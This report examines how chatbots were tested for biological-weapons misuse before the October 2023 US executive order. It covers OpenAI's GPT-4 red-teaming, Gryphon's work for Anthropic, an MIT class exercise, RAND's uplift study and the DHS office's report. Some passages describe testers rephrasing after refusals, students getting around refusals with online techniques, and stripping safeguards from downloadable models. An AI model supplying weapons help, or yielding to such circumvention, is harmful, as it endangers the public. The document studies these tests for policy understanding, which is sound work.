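# US biodefense agencies and the testing of chatbots for biological misuse before October 2023

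## The agencies, the tests and the October 2023 order

A chatbot lets people converse with a large language model, a system that learns patterns from a great mass of text and produces text in reply. The text it learns from can include biology textbooks and research papers. From late 2022, AI developers (the companies that train such models) and outside researchers ran tests to see whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. The US government agencies that work on defense against biological attack left very little public record of similar tests before 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed his administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on artificial intelligence. The order gave the departments quite different tasks, most of which were not tests.

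Chatbots are also only one kind of AI that worries people in biosecurity. In its reading of the order, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes chatbots from biological design tools such as AlphaFold, which predict or design molecules. A malicious person might use a chatbot to gather information and plan an attack. The fear with design tools is that someone could create a new toxin or pathogen, or change a known sequence just enough to get past the companies that screen orders for custom DNA. A study of design tools therefore provides little information about chatbots.

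### Three ways to test a chatbot

Expert red-teaming is the loosest method. An expert, such as a virologist, plays the attacker, asking the chatbot for help with one stage of a weapon after another, rephrasing when it refuses and following up on promising answers. The expert then judges whether the answers were right and whether they would have been hard to get elsewhere. This method lets the tester pursue unexpected answers, which is impossible with a prepared script, but another expert may judge the results differently. In section 3(d) of the order, the Biden Administration defined red-teaming more broadly as any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, including discriminatory output as well as advice on pathogens.

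A fixed question set, or benchmark, grades a model against an answer key instead of relying on an expert's judgment. Testers write questions on topics such as growing viruses or rescuing a failed experiment, put them all to the model and report the share of correct answers, often beside the score of human specialists. The test is easy to repeat on a new model. A high score is evidence of knowledge, but an attacker also needs materials, laboratory skill and time. Publishing the questions is difficult because those closest to weapons are the riskiest to release, and any that are online may end up in the next model's training data.

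An uplift experiment measures how much better people do at a harmful task with a chatbot than with other tools such as a search engine. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the chatbot and the internet, while the other can use only the internet. Graders score the results without knowing which group produced them, and the uplift is the chatbot group's average score minus the comparison group's. CSET cautions that the risk from chatbots should be considered in the context of existing risks. The comparison group provides that context by showing what people can already do without the chatbot, so a correct answer that anyone can find with a search engine does not count as uplift.

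This kind of trial needs many volunteers. With n volunteers in each group and a standard deviation of s points in their scores, chance alone typically moves the difference between the averages by about s√(2/n). Suppose that scores run from 0 to 10 and s is 2. With 12 people in each group, the figure is 0.8 points, and a real uplift of one point would be hard to tell from chance. With 50 in each group, it falls to 0.4, and the same uplift would probably show. Researchers also can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so the task has to be a written plan or a harmless laboratory exercise, and what the results imply about a real attack remains a matter of judgment.

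With any of the three methods, a tester needs only a public account to learn what an ordinary user can get out of a chatbot with its refusals in place. Testing a model before release requires the developer's consent, but the findings arrive while the developer can still change the model. The developer may also offer a version without the training that makes it refuse, which gives a better view of what the model can do. Outsiders can strip the safeguards themselves once a developer releases a model for download, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023. In *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an annotated version of the order from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre puts the cost of modifying a trained model at a few hundred dollars.

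From the day ChatGPT opened to the public, an agency could test it on biology without a special arrangement with the developer, though the agency may have needed permission from its own management. In section 10.1(f) of the October 2023 order, the Biden Administration discouraged agencies from imposing general bans on generative AI, which suggests that some had done so or were considering it.

### What the agencies are for

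Congress created the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (the CWMD Office) inside the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in December 2018 from offices for nuclear detection and health affairs. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, it coordinates with other federal efforts and develops the department's strategy and policy against unauthorized chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) materials, devices and agents. Its head is the Secretary's principal adviser on such weapons. The statute covers developing these things as well as possessing and using them, so the office's work could include concern with a chatbot's advice, but the statute does not require it to examine software. Congress set the office to expire on 21 December 2023, 52 days after Biden signed the order, but the office was still operating in 2024 and wrote the department's report under the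 order.

The Chemical and Biological Defense Program develops protection for the armed forces. *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense*, a page from the Department of War (called the Department of Defense in 2023), puts the program's budget at about $1.7 billion and lists its products as early warning, protective equipment, decontamination, diagnostics and medical countermeasures. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires the Secretary of Defense to assign overall coordination to a single office and makes the Army the executive agent for coordinating and integrating the research.

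The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) is part of the Department of Health and Human Services. Congress created it in 2006 to work with companies on vaccines, drugs and diagnostics for emergencies, from advanced research through to purchase. In its strategic plan for 2022 to 2026, BARDA (2022) counts 62 Food and Drug Administration approvals, licensures and clearances for products it supported. Its mission covers both deliberate attacks and natural outbreaks, but it addresses them only through medical products or the capacity to make them. The mission statement does not include finding out who might cause an outbreak or what might help them do it.

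The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories are research institutions. The department's *Office of Science Laboratories* describes Los Alamos and Sandia chiefly by their work on nuclear weapons and Livermore as a leader in national security science. Livermore's missions also include biosecurity and the prevention of CBRN incidents, according to the Texas A&M University System, and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *America's National Laboratory System* includes the detection of biological weapons in the laboratories' security role. Los Alamos, for example, has weapons scientists, biologists and supercomputers in one institution, which may help explain why the most technical task in the order went to the Energy Department.

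### From ChatGPT to the order

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 14 March 2023 it released GPT-4, along with a document on the model's risks that described red-teaming by outside experts. On 21 July seven AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to test their models for biosecurity and other risks before release.

Later that month Dario Amodei, the head of the developer Anthropic, told a Senate Judiciary hearing that, by a straightforward extrapolation from existing systems, AI tools could greatly speed up work on biological weapons within two to three years. Bill Drexel, who recounts the testimony for CNAS, wrote that the truth of this forecast was yet to be seen, but that the order suggested the government was taking the threat very seriously.

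In mid-October RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the government, published early results from its red-team study. A contractor's slide of 24 October listed an unnamed US government client for work on the biological misuse of chatbots. Biden signed the order on 30 October.

### Who had to do what

Section 4 of the order contains the tasks related to AI and biological weapons. The Biden Administration set the deadlines in days, so the calendar dates below are counted from 30 October 2023.

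| Department | Task | Deadline | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Guidelines for developers' red-teaming; an initiative on guidance and benchmarks, with biosecurity as one focus (4.1(a)) | 270 days (26 July 2024) | Standards for tests |
| Energy | A plan for tools that evaluate whether models can produce biological, chemical, nuclear and other threats (4.1(b)) | 270 days (26 July 2024) | Building tests |
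| Commerce | A duty on developers to report red-team results, including results on biological weapons (4.2(a)) | 90 days (28 January 2024) | Collecting developers' results |
| Homeland Security | An evaluation of how AI misuse could enable CBRN threats, and a report to the President (4.4(a)(i)) | 180 days (27 April 2024) | Assessment, with or without tests |
| Defense | A contract with the National Academies for a study of AI and biosecurity (4.4(a)(ii)) | 120 days (27 February 2024) | Commissioning a study |

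The Department of Energy's task came closest to testing. The Secretary had to develop a plan for evaluation tools and testbeds and carry it out as far as the law and available funding allowed. The tools had to assess what AI systems might soon be able to do as well as what they could already do. The department also had to develop guardrails against the same threats. Biden told the Secretary to use existing solutions where possible and to consult AI developers, academics and third-party evaluators as appropriate. That instruction makes most sense if people outside the department already had useful methods.

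Commerce's work, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was mostly meant to help other testers. In the reporting duty in 4.2(a), the Biden Administration built on a practice that developers had already begun. Until NIST had issued its guidance, companies had to hand over the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on lowering the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors, so a company that had run no such test had nothing to report under that clause.

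The duty also applied to few models, if any, at the time. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, it covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Scharre reports for CNAS that officials chose the figure to cover future systems rather than existing ones, and that leaked information put GPT-4 at around 2×10^25, a fifth of the threshold. He writes that the computation used to train large models doubles roughly every ten months. At that pace a fivefold increase takes about 23 months, so the chatbots tested by October 2023 probably all fell below the threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, but those models are closer to design tools than to chatbots. Scharre also points out that the order does not specify what would happen if officials found a company's safety measures inadequate.

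Section 4.4(a) required the Secretary of Homeland Security to evaluate the potential for AI misuse in CBRN threats, and to consult experts from the Energy Department, AI developers, universities and third-party evaluators about what models could do. Officials could meet the duty to evaluate by running a model through a set of questions, or by interviewing people who had done so. The Secretary's report to the President had to identify the types of model that might present CBRN risks and recommend rules for training, publication and use, including requirements for safety evaluations. CSET asked at the time what framework the experts would use to compare biological risk with and without AI tools. Section 4.4(a) did not require an uplift experiment, which is one way to make that comparison.

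Defense had 120 days to enter into the contract, but the order set no date for the finished study. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, were to study how AI can raise biosecurity risks, "including risks from generative AI models trained on biological data", as well as the government's pathogen datasets and the use of AI to reduce the risks. Those terms covered chatbots, though they emphasized models trained on biological data, and the order did not require Defense to test any chatbot.

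Section 4.4(b) also required DHS to develop a framework for "structured evaluation and stress testing" of the screening that DNA suppliers apply to their orders. These tests assess the suppliers' screening systems, not AI models.

BARDA does not appear in sections 4.1 to 4.4. This means little by itself, because Biden mostly addressed cabinet secretaries, and the CWMD Office and the Chemical and Biological Defense Program do not appear either. But Biden gave each of the secretaries over those two bodies a task on AI and biological weapons, while the four sections mention the health secretary, who oversees BARDA, only as someone to consult about DNA screening.

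Later sections of the order gave the health department substantial duties of its own. Section 8(b) required it to set up an AI task force within 90 days and produce a strategic plan within a year of that, work out how to check the quality of AI in health care, and create an "AI safety program" within 365 days. This program was for patient safety and would track clinical errors that AI causes in health care settings. Section 5.2(e) covered grants for medical AI, and section 7.2(b) covered the use of algorithms in public benefits.

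CSET lists section 8(b) among the parts of the order that single out models that could help with biological weapons, but the section's wording only weakly supports that reading. The health department's strategy on AI in drug development had to consider risks identified by the work under section 4. DHS, in turn, was to consider results from 8(b), as appropriate, when it assessed the benefits of AI in countering CBRN threats. Neither clause required the health department to test a chatbot for biological misuse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care*, the department's strategic plan came out on 10 January 2025, ten days before President Donald Trump revoked the order.

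## The tests on record before the order, and who commissioned them

The agencies' public record looks thin mainly in comparison with the chatbot testing others were doing in the same months. Two AI developers, a consulting firm, a university class and RAND took part in work on biological misuse before October 2023. Their tests varied widely in quality, and the most careful one found no measurable effect.

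### Expert testing of GPT-4

In August 2022, about three months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and began recruiting outside experts to test it. More than 50 took part, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023. The card lists 13 fields of expertise, including biological risk, chemistry, nuclear risks, law and education. The testers could use an early version with few safeguards as well as versions closer to the public release.

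For the part on weapons, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 could supply the information someone would need to develop, acquire or disperse nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. The testers put a set of questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. Using GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without reducing accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main risk was that the model could produce public but hard-to-find information in a form a non-expert could understand. People without formal scientific training had the most to gain. But many of the answers were too vague or impractical to use, and longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes. Access to GPT-4 was also not enough by itself, because an attacker would need materials and equipment that are often difficult to get.

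The comparison with search engines is a rough measure of uplift, but OpenAI did not publish how many questions it used, how many people tried them or how long they took. It also described the four kinds of weapon together, so the hours saved may have come from questions about chemistry or radiation. Gaulkin (2023) reported in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*) that GPT-4's speed had not been rigorously tested against other methods. None of the testers he contacted gave details of specific tests.

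The testers who did talk to reporters disagreed about how worried to be. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations spent about ten hours on the model, mostly on a version without safeguards, and told Gaulkin that she "didn't think it was that scary". But she asked it about disinformation, hacking and military systems, not biology. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, was more alarmed. He told Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, a *Financial Times* article, that when he prompted the model, it proposed a molecule with potential as a chemical weapon. OpenAI wrote in the system card that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. White had connected GPT-4 to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, which may explain the difference.

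OpenAI paid for this work. *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023), published by White's university, the University of Rochester, describes him as a person the company paid to try to make the model do something bad. Most of the testers Murgia interviewed received about $100 an hour, and each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model. If OpenAI paid 50 people at that rate, it spent between $50,000 and $200,000 on testers across all fields. Any of the agencies could have afforded that, but they would have needed OpenAI's agreement to take part.

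The government played a small part. OpenAI thanked its testers by name in its acknowledgements, but did not list their employers or thank any agency. Heather Frase, a tester from CSET, had expertise in using AI for intelligence and in operational tests of major defense systems, but she examined whether GPT-4 could help with crimes. Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, and Paul Scharre of CNAS commented on drafts. OpenAI chose the testers for their research or experience in each field. It conceded that its way of finding them probably favored the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

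The card was still unusual for its time. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Cambridge, told Gaulkin that he had read policy papers on such risks as a future threat, but could not recall a developer describing what a particular system had done when tested. He also warned that a company testing its own model may feel pressure to hide what it finds.

### Gryphon's questions for Anthropic

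Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consulting firm, began working with AI developers in February 2023, a month before GPT-4 came out. Anthropic asked the firm to red-team its models. The main account of the work is the *Written Statement* (2023) that Rocco Casagrande, Gryphon's executive chair, gave to a Senate forum on 6 December, five weeks after the order. Casagrande included only what he could share publicly and did not date each piece of work, so some of it may have taken place after October.

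Gryphon staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology wrote several dozen questions about critical gaps in an attacker's knowledge, covering the whole course of an attack from the choice of agent to the choice of target. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, they asked every question at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and some critical ones nearly every time. One team member, who had done postdoctoral research on a virus capable of causing a pandemic, found that the models could help with common problems in that work at the level of a postdoctoral researcher.

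Answering correctly "at least sometimes" is an easy standard to meet. A model that is right one time in five has about an 89 percent chance of giving at least one correct answer in ten attempts (1 − 0.8^10). Gryphon's virologists could recognize the correct answer, but an attacker who needed the chatbot's help might not. The questions that the models nearly always got right are stronger evidence, but Casagrande gave no percentages for them and did not say which models Gryphon tested or whether their safeguards were on.

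He pointed out that the exercise could not show whether the knowledge was enough to make an attack possible, or whether a chatbot was a better source of it than a search engine or a library.

Gryphon also looked at how quickly the models were improving. With the developers' help, it tested versions that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year before, using more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times. The earlier versions did significantly worse. The repetition makes this comparison much more reliable. When a model is right half the time, its score over ten attempts has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so two versions could easily look different by chance. Over 10,000 attempts, the standard error is half a point. Casagrande's wording leaves open whether he meant 10,000 attempts per question or in total, but if he meant in total, the standard error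 for each question would still be only about two points.

Casagrande concluded from this that Gryphon had done its study at an unusual moment. He wrote that Gryphon would probably have found the risk to be low a year earlier, because the models did not understand scientific concepts then, and that models that could truly help with misuse might already be available a year after the study.

If Casagrande was right, an agency that tried the public chatbots in late 2022 would have had good reason to lose interest, but its findings would have been out of date within months. GPT-4 already existed in late 2022, but only OpenAI and the people it gave access to could use it. Casagrande did not explain how the developers simulated the earlier models, so his judgment is hard to check. His firm also sold this kind of testing, so it stood to benefit commercially if the subject seemed urgent.

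Casagrande did not say who paid Gryphon. He wrote that the leading AI companies "have engaged us to lend our expertise in biosecurity", which sounds like ordinary consulting work, and Anthropic is the most likely payer for the tests it requested. In a second project with Anthropic, Gryphon held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts on the kinds of misuse that Anthropic should train its models not to help with. Casagrande described no government role in this work, although the White House received a briefing on the subject in 2023 and Gryphon's slide from that October lists an unnamed US government client.

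### A class at MIT

In June 2023, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a test that needed neither a developer's help nor a team of biologists. In an MIT course called "Safeguarding the Future", students and instructors without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four and had one hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. People with graduate training in the sciences did not take part. The groups used GPT-4, with a limit of 25 questions, as well as GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several other chatbots.

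Within the hour, the chatbots had named candidate viruses, pointed the groups to published methods and described weaknesses in the checks on people who order DNA. Two of the groups got around occasional refusals with techniques they found online, while the third met no refusals.

Soice and colleagues called this a qualitative classroom exercise and acknowledged that they kept no detailed records and did not repeat prompts. No group worked without a chatbot, and the students could also use search engines on their own devices, so the exercise cannot show how much the chatbots added. The students had heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics earlier in the course, so they probably knew better than most people what to ask.

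The paper's conclusions go further than this evidence allows. In the abstract, Soice and colleagues predicted that language models will make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify them, "even to people with little or no laboratory training". Nobody in the class tried laboratory work or had time to go through a protocol with a chatbot. The researchers accepted that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process, but they attributed this more to the public's limited knowledge of suitable viruses than to weaknesses in the chatbots.

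The exercise is a useful comparison for the agencies because it needed only about ten people, an hour and some publicly available chatbots. Any biodefense office could have repeated it in an afternoon and had its own virologists check the answers.

Soice and colleagues named no funder or government role. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who conceived the study, was also affiliated with two biosecurity organizations, SecureBio and the SecureDNA Foundation. The paper recommends screening DNA orders, which SecureDNA works on, and having outside specialists in catastrophic biological risk test large new models before the public gets access. Esvelt and Emily Soice also contributed to a second paper in 2023, with Gopal and others, on whether releasing future models for download would give many people access to pandemic agents. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) cites that second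 paper.

### RAND's comparison with the internet

RAND was the only one of these testers to randomly assign people to work with or without a chatbot. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 12 teams of three who played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a chatbot that RAND called LLM A, and one had the internet and a different chatbot, LLM B. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person.

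Eight experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four judging the biology and four the operational side. They met for two days to discuss their differences before giving final scores. RAND also added three teams with unusual backgrounds to one scenario, which brought the number of participants to 45, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon.

RAND published its method and early results in October 2023, about two weeks before the order. It reported that chatbots sometimes produced worrying answers, but could not yet say whether those answers helped an attacker more than the internet did. RAND announced the final result on 25 January 2024 in its newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024).

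Plans from teams with a chatbot scored an average of 0.22 points lower than those from internet-only teams. The p-value was 0.64, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The judges did not consider any team's plan satisfactory.

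With so few teams, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of chatbot access from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, and plans written without a chatbot averaged only 3.5. Mouton and colleagues thought a team's makeup mattered more than its access to a chatbot. The two teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models scored lowest and third-lowest, even though both had a chatbot. A team skilled at getting around safeguards scored highest, but its members relied mainly on the scientific literature, and fewer experts judged their plan.

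The safeguards also affected the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and several of its users went back to Google. LLM B refused less often, but its users had to check its answers. The study therefore measured how useful these chatbots were with their safeguards in place, and a model without them might have helped more.

Walsh (2024), in a *Bulletin* article on the limits of recent studies, quotes RAND as concluding that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. That conclusion is too broad for a study of two chatbots and 12 main teams. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful, and wanted to repeat the work with more models and people.

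### Casagrande's account of the RAND study

Casagrande had described the study to the Senate seven weeks before the final report, and his account differs from the report's. He wrote that groups with a chatbot planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, but that there was no significant difference on the science. He called the finding preliminary because there were so few teams.

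Part of the disagreement comes from how RAND combined the biology and operational scores. Because an attack needs both, RAND used the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two scores. A low score on either side pulls this down more than it would an ordinary average. One team with LLM A, for instance, got 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave a combined score of 2.37. An ordinary average would have been about 2.9. An advantage in operational planning could therefore disappear from the main result.

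The final operational scores still give only limited support to the advantage Casagrande described. Working back from the combined and biology scores gives an operational average of about 3.9 for the teams with LLM A, 2.8 for those with LLM B and 3.1 for those with only the internet. LLM A may have helped, but each group had only four teams, and a standard t-test gives a p-value of about 0.11, which is not statistically significant. For the two chatbots together, the advantage is only 0.3 points, well within the range of chance. Casagrande may have been working from an earlier analysis.

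Gryphon's alarming results for Anthropic and RAND's null result are compatible. An expert with a prepared list of questions can get correct answers from a model that is of little use to a team that doesn't know what to ask. Casagrande similarly suggested that many of RAND's participants were unfamiliar with language models and may not have used them well. He also thought the models might still make too many errors to support a scientific plan with many steps.

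### Who paid for the RAND study

RAND paid for this study with its own money, which Mouton and colleagues describe as "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations". They do not name the supporters or identify any outside client. RAND runs research centers that the federal government funds, and some of the operating income may have begun as fees for government work. Mouton and colleagues credit Matheny with emphasizing the importance of RAND's research on AI and biological risks, and thank AI developers for secure access to the models.

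The researchers used no classified information, and nobody needed a security clearance to take part. James Michael Gilmore, a former director of operational testing at the Defense Department, reviewed the paper, but he was by then an adjunct at the Institute for Defense Analyses. His review links the study to the defense world but does not make the department a participant.

| Test | Commissioner | Funder | Testers | Government role |
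|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 expert testing, August 2022 to March 2023 | OpenAI | OpenAI | More than 50 outside experts across all fields | No agency role stated; one tester had expertise in defense testing |
| Red-teaming of Anthropic's models, from February 2023 | Anthropic | Not stated; probably Anthropic | Gryphon Scientific | None stated |
| MIT classroom exercise, published June 2023 | Kevin Esvelt, through an MIT course | Not stated | Three groups of non-scientist students and instructors | None stated |
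| RAND study, early results October 2023, final report January 2024 | RAND | RAND, from gifts and operating income | 27 researchers from RAND and 18 from Gryphon | No agency client stated; a former Defense Department testing director reviewed the paper |

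## The Department of Homeland Security

DHS started to organize its work on AI six months before the order, but focused on problems other than biological weapons. On 20 April 2023 Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, signed a memo that created an Artificial Intelligence Task Force. He wrote that advances in generative AI would "drastically alter the threat landscape", according to Federal News Network. He gave the Task Force four priorities. Three were to work out how AI could screen cargo and spot the products of forced labor, help stop the flow of fentanyl, and identify and rescue victims of online child sexual abuse. The fourth was to assess, with partners in government, industry and universities, how AI affects the department's ability to secure critical infrastructure.

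Three of those priorities were ways for the department to use AI, and only the infrastructure work concerned what AI might do to the country's security. The memo did not rule out later work on biological weapons, since Mayorkas was setting the Task Force's initial efforts. The Task Force had 45 days to propose milestones and then had to report progress every 60 days for the rest of its first year.

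One of its two leaders, Dimitri Kusnezov, ran the Science and Technology Directorate, the department's research arm. The directorate has historically tested new sensors for biological agents in New York City (Wilkinson 2026, *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*). Biodefense was therefore part of Kusnezov's job before he took on AI.

At least one senior DHS official had also considered that AI might help with biological attacks. On 6 April, about three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 and two weeks before Mayorkas signed the memo, Jen Easterly spoke at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Easterly led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS. She named the "weaponization" of genetic engineering and biotechnology, along with cyber attacks, as possible threats from rapid advances in AI, and called AI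 the biggest issue of the century. She did not mention any tests, and biology was not her agency's field.

In a letter of 15 May, published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), Representative Nancy Mace complained that Mayorkas had set the Task Force four tasks without using the words "border security". She also worried that the administration's work on AI was fragmented, but she did not mention biological weapons. She asked for a staff briefing within ten days.

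Mayorkas had also asked the Homeland Security Advisory Council, a panel of outside advisers, to set up two subcommittees on AI. One studied how AI could help the department's missions, and the other studied threats from hostile uses of AI, which would most naturally have included biological weapons. In September the council approved the report on missions, Federal News Network reported. The department's other AI announcements that month were also about its own work. In a news release, DHS (2023) named Eric Hysen, the Task Force's other leader, as its first Chief AI Officer and introduced policies that he said would keep its use of AI free from discrimination.

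### The threat assessment of September 2023

The *Homeland Threat Assessment*, published in September 2023, was the department's main public statement on threats before the order. The department's intelligence offices wrote it with information from the rest of the department and from the US intelligence agencies. It covers the most pressing threats of the coming year under four headings: public safety, the border, critical infrastructure and the economy.

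The analysts paid considerable attention to chatbots, but as a source of false information. They wrote that hundreds of websites had already used a public chatbot to generate content, some of it false or misleading. In one example, a Chinese government-controlled news site used generative AI to spread a false claim that the United States was running a laboratory in Kazakhstan to create biological weapons. In the executive summary, they also warned that AI would help hackers attack more victims, faster and with less chance of detection.

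The public safety section ends with a short box on CBRN threats. The analysts expected these threats to persist into 2024 but thought deliberate use against the United States would probably be limited. In the box's one sentence on AI, they warned that the growing use of AI in science, especially biotechnology, could lead to the "deliberate and incidental creation of novel chemical compounds" that endanger public health.

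That sentence has little to do with the tests of the previous months. OpenAI, Gryphon and the MIT class had looked at whether a chatbot could explain what scientists already know, whereas inventing a new compound mainly requires design tools. The sentence also describes the product as a chemical, although it mentions biotechnology. Pathogens appear in a separate sentence of the box, about the spread of laboratories that handle them. By then OpenAI had published its account of the GPT-4 tests, and the MIT paper had been public for three months, so DHS's analysts had both to draw on.

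The assessment's one-year horizon may explain much of this. Dario Amodei had warned the Senate in July about risks two to three years away, so an analyst who fully agreed with him could still have left the subject out of an assessment for 2024. Readers also cannot tell from the public assessment what the same analysts wrote in classified papers.

### What the CWMD Office tested

Mary Ellen Callahan took charge of the CWMD Office in August 2023. She had been Disney's assistant general counsel for privacy and cybersecurity, as she told the podcast Washington AI Network (2024). *Securing our Nation from WMDs* (Callahan, 2024), which she presented to a House subcommittee on 20 March 2024, gives the fullest description of the office at that time.

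She mostly described equipment and training. BioWatch, the office's best-known biological program, tests the air for the genetic material of certain agents in more than 30 metropolitan areas, where over a third of Americans live. Another program collects reports of outbreaks in people, animals and crops. The office had bought more than 36,000 personal radiation detectors since fiscal 2020 and lent detection equipment to police at large events. It asked for $418 million for fiscal 2025 to pay for these programs and 259 federal staff.

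The office had a Test and Evaluation Division, but its job was to check that the detection equipment the office bought was effective and suitable. Chatbots are not detection equipment, so someone would have had to decide that testing them was part of the office's work.

Callahan's staff already used AI for cargo screening, disease surveillance and detection. She told Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* that the office was using AI to refine the algorithms that identify dangerous materials and to search published content for signs of a biological threat. These projects gave the office some experience with AI, but they dealt with detecting attacks rather than with what a chatbot can teach an attacker.

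The office's Intelligence Division is the group most likely to have done any earlier work that was never made public. It produced 263 intelligence products in fiscal 2023, which ended a month before Biden signed the order, as well as an annual threat assessment for senior officials. Its customers included the State Department and the Food and Drug Administration. One of those products could easily have covered chatbots without anyone outside government learning of it, though Callahan mentioned none that did.

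### Writing the report under threat of closure

Mayorkas assigned the CWMD Office to write the report on AI and CBRN threats that the order required. At that point the office had less than eight weeks of legal authority left.

Members of both parties in Congress wanted to keep the office beyond the five years set by its founding law. They first sought a seven-year extension but settled for two after seeing the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, according to Federal News Network. On 11 December 2023, ten days before the deadline, the House unanimously passed the two-year extension, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2023) announced. The bill also required the office to report to Congress on how it would improve morale, which the bill's sponsor, Representative Anthony D'Esposito, acknowledged was a problem in the Congressional Record (2023). The Senate did not act on the bill.

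The office survived because Congress postponed its termination date a few months at a time. Federal News Network wrote in March 2024 that the office's authorization had expired in December, but on the same day Bennie Thompson (2024), the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in his *Subcommittee Hearing Statement* that it was due to end that Friday, 22 March. Federal News Network was probably giving the original date, and Thompson the date under a temporary extension. The extensions most likely came in the stopgap spending laws that kept the government open that winter. In July, Callahan told the podcast that Congress had suspended the termination and extended the office.

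The uncertainty led staff to leave. Between October 2023 and February 2024 the office lost 24 federal employees, about a tenth of the total. Twelve left in December, more than three times the usual number for a month. Callahan said the 24 had over 300 years of combined experience, an average of more than 12 years each. She told the subcommittee that the threat of termination had been a distraction in the autumn, and she held a series of staff meetings, mainly about whether the office would close.

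She did not say how many of the people who left had been working on AI. But most of them left during the first four months of a six-month assignment, which probably made an ambitious program of tests less likely. The threat of closure also gave the office a reason to do the assignment well. Callahan told the podcast that the report, and how her office had involved developers, agencies and other countries in it, demonstrated the office's value. A report that all of those parties could accept was useful to an office that needed support in Congress.

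### How the office prepared the report

The office finished the 24-page report in late April 2024, at about the deadline, but the department first released only a fact sheet. The President's advisers recommended making the whole report public. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, dates the full report's release to Friday 21 June, while Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) gives Monday 24 June.

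Callahan said that her staff talked to every major developer of large language models, as well as to allied governments, trade associations, think tanks and academics. They then shared their findings with the other agencies "pretty extensively and repeatedly". Mayorkas also listed the Energy Department and outside firms that evaluate models among the contributors.

Callahan told the House subcommittee in March that the office was "evaluating" threats from AI. When she explained on the podcast how it had done so, she said whom it had consulted but did not describe any test of its own, and the order did not require one.

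Her best-known description of the risk also sounds secondhand. In an interview for FedScoop's *DHS official*, published before the full report, she said that "they say ChatGPT is like having an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder". Some people expected later models to be more like a graduate student. Gryphon's team was more worried and had compared the models' help to that of a postdoctoral researcher. The two descriptions may refer to different models or to different parts of biology. The office had no test of its own, so it could not easily tell which was more accurate.

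### What it concluded

The office concentrated on chemical and biological weapons because, Callahan told Nover, AI was further along in those fields and some models had already learned chemical and biological formulas from public sources. The Energy Department was separately preparing a classified report on nuclear threats.

On the podcast she summed up the report's finding on present danger: "AI has not yet made creating a chemical or biological threat easier." But the report predicted that AI would lower the barrier for people who want to design new molecules, raising the risk that some of them would plan and carry out attacks, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024), an article on the findings. It also found that some current chemical and biological models failed often, produced made-up results and relied on doubtful data. The report predicted that accuracy would improve, but AI experts cited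 by Axios said some of the errors may be inherent in how the models work.

These statements are compatible if the first is about 2024 and the others are about later years. They are harder to reconcile with Callahan's March testimony that public AI models already gave scientists an "enhanced ability" to think up new biological and chemical agents and to fix experiments that go wrong. Help with those steps would make part of a trained scientist's work easier. She may have meant that no complete attack had become easier, since the physical work remained hard. The January RAND study, which found no measurable benefit from chatbots, is consistent with that view, but it too was about planning and involved only a few teams.

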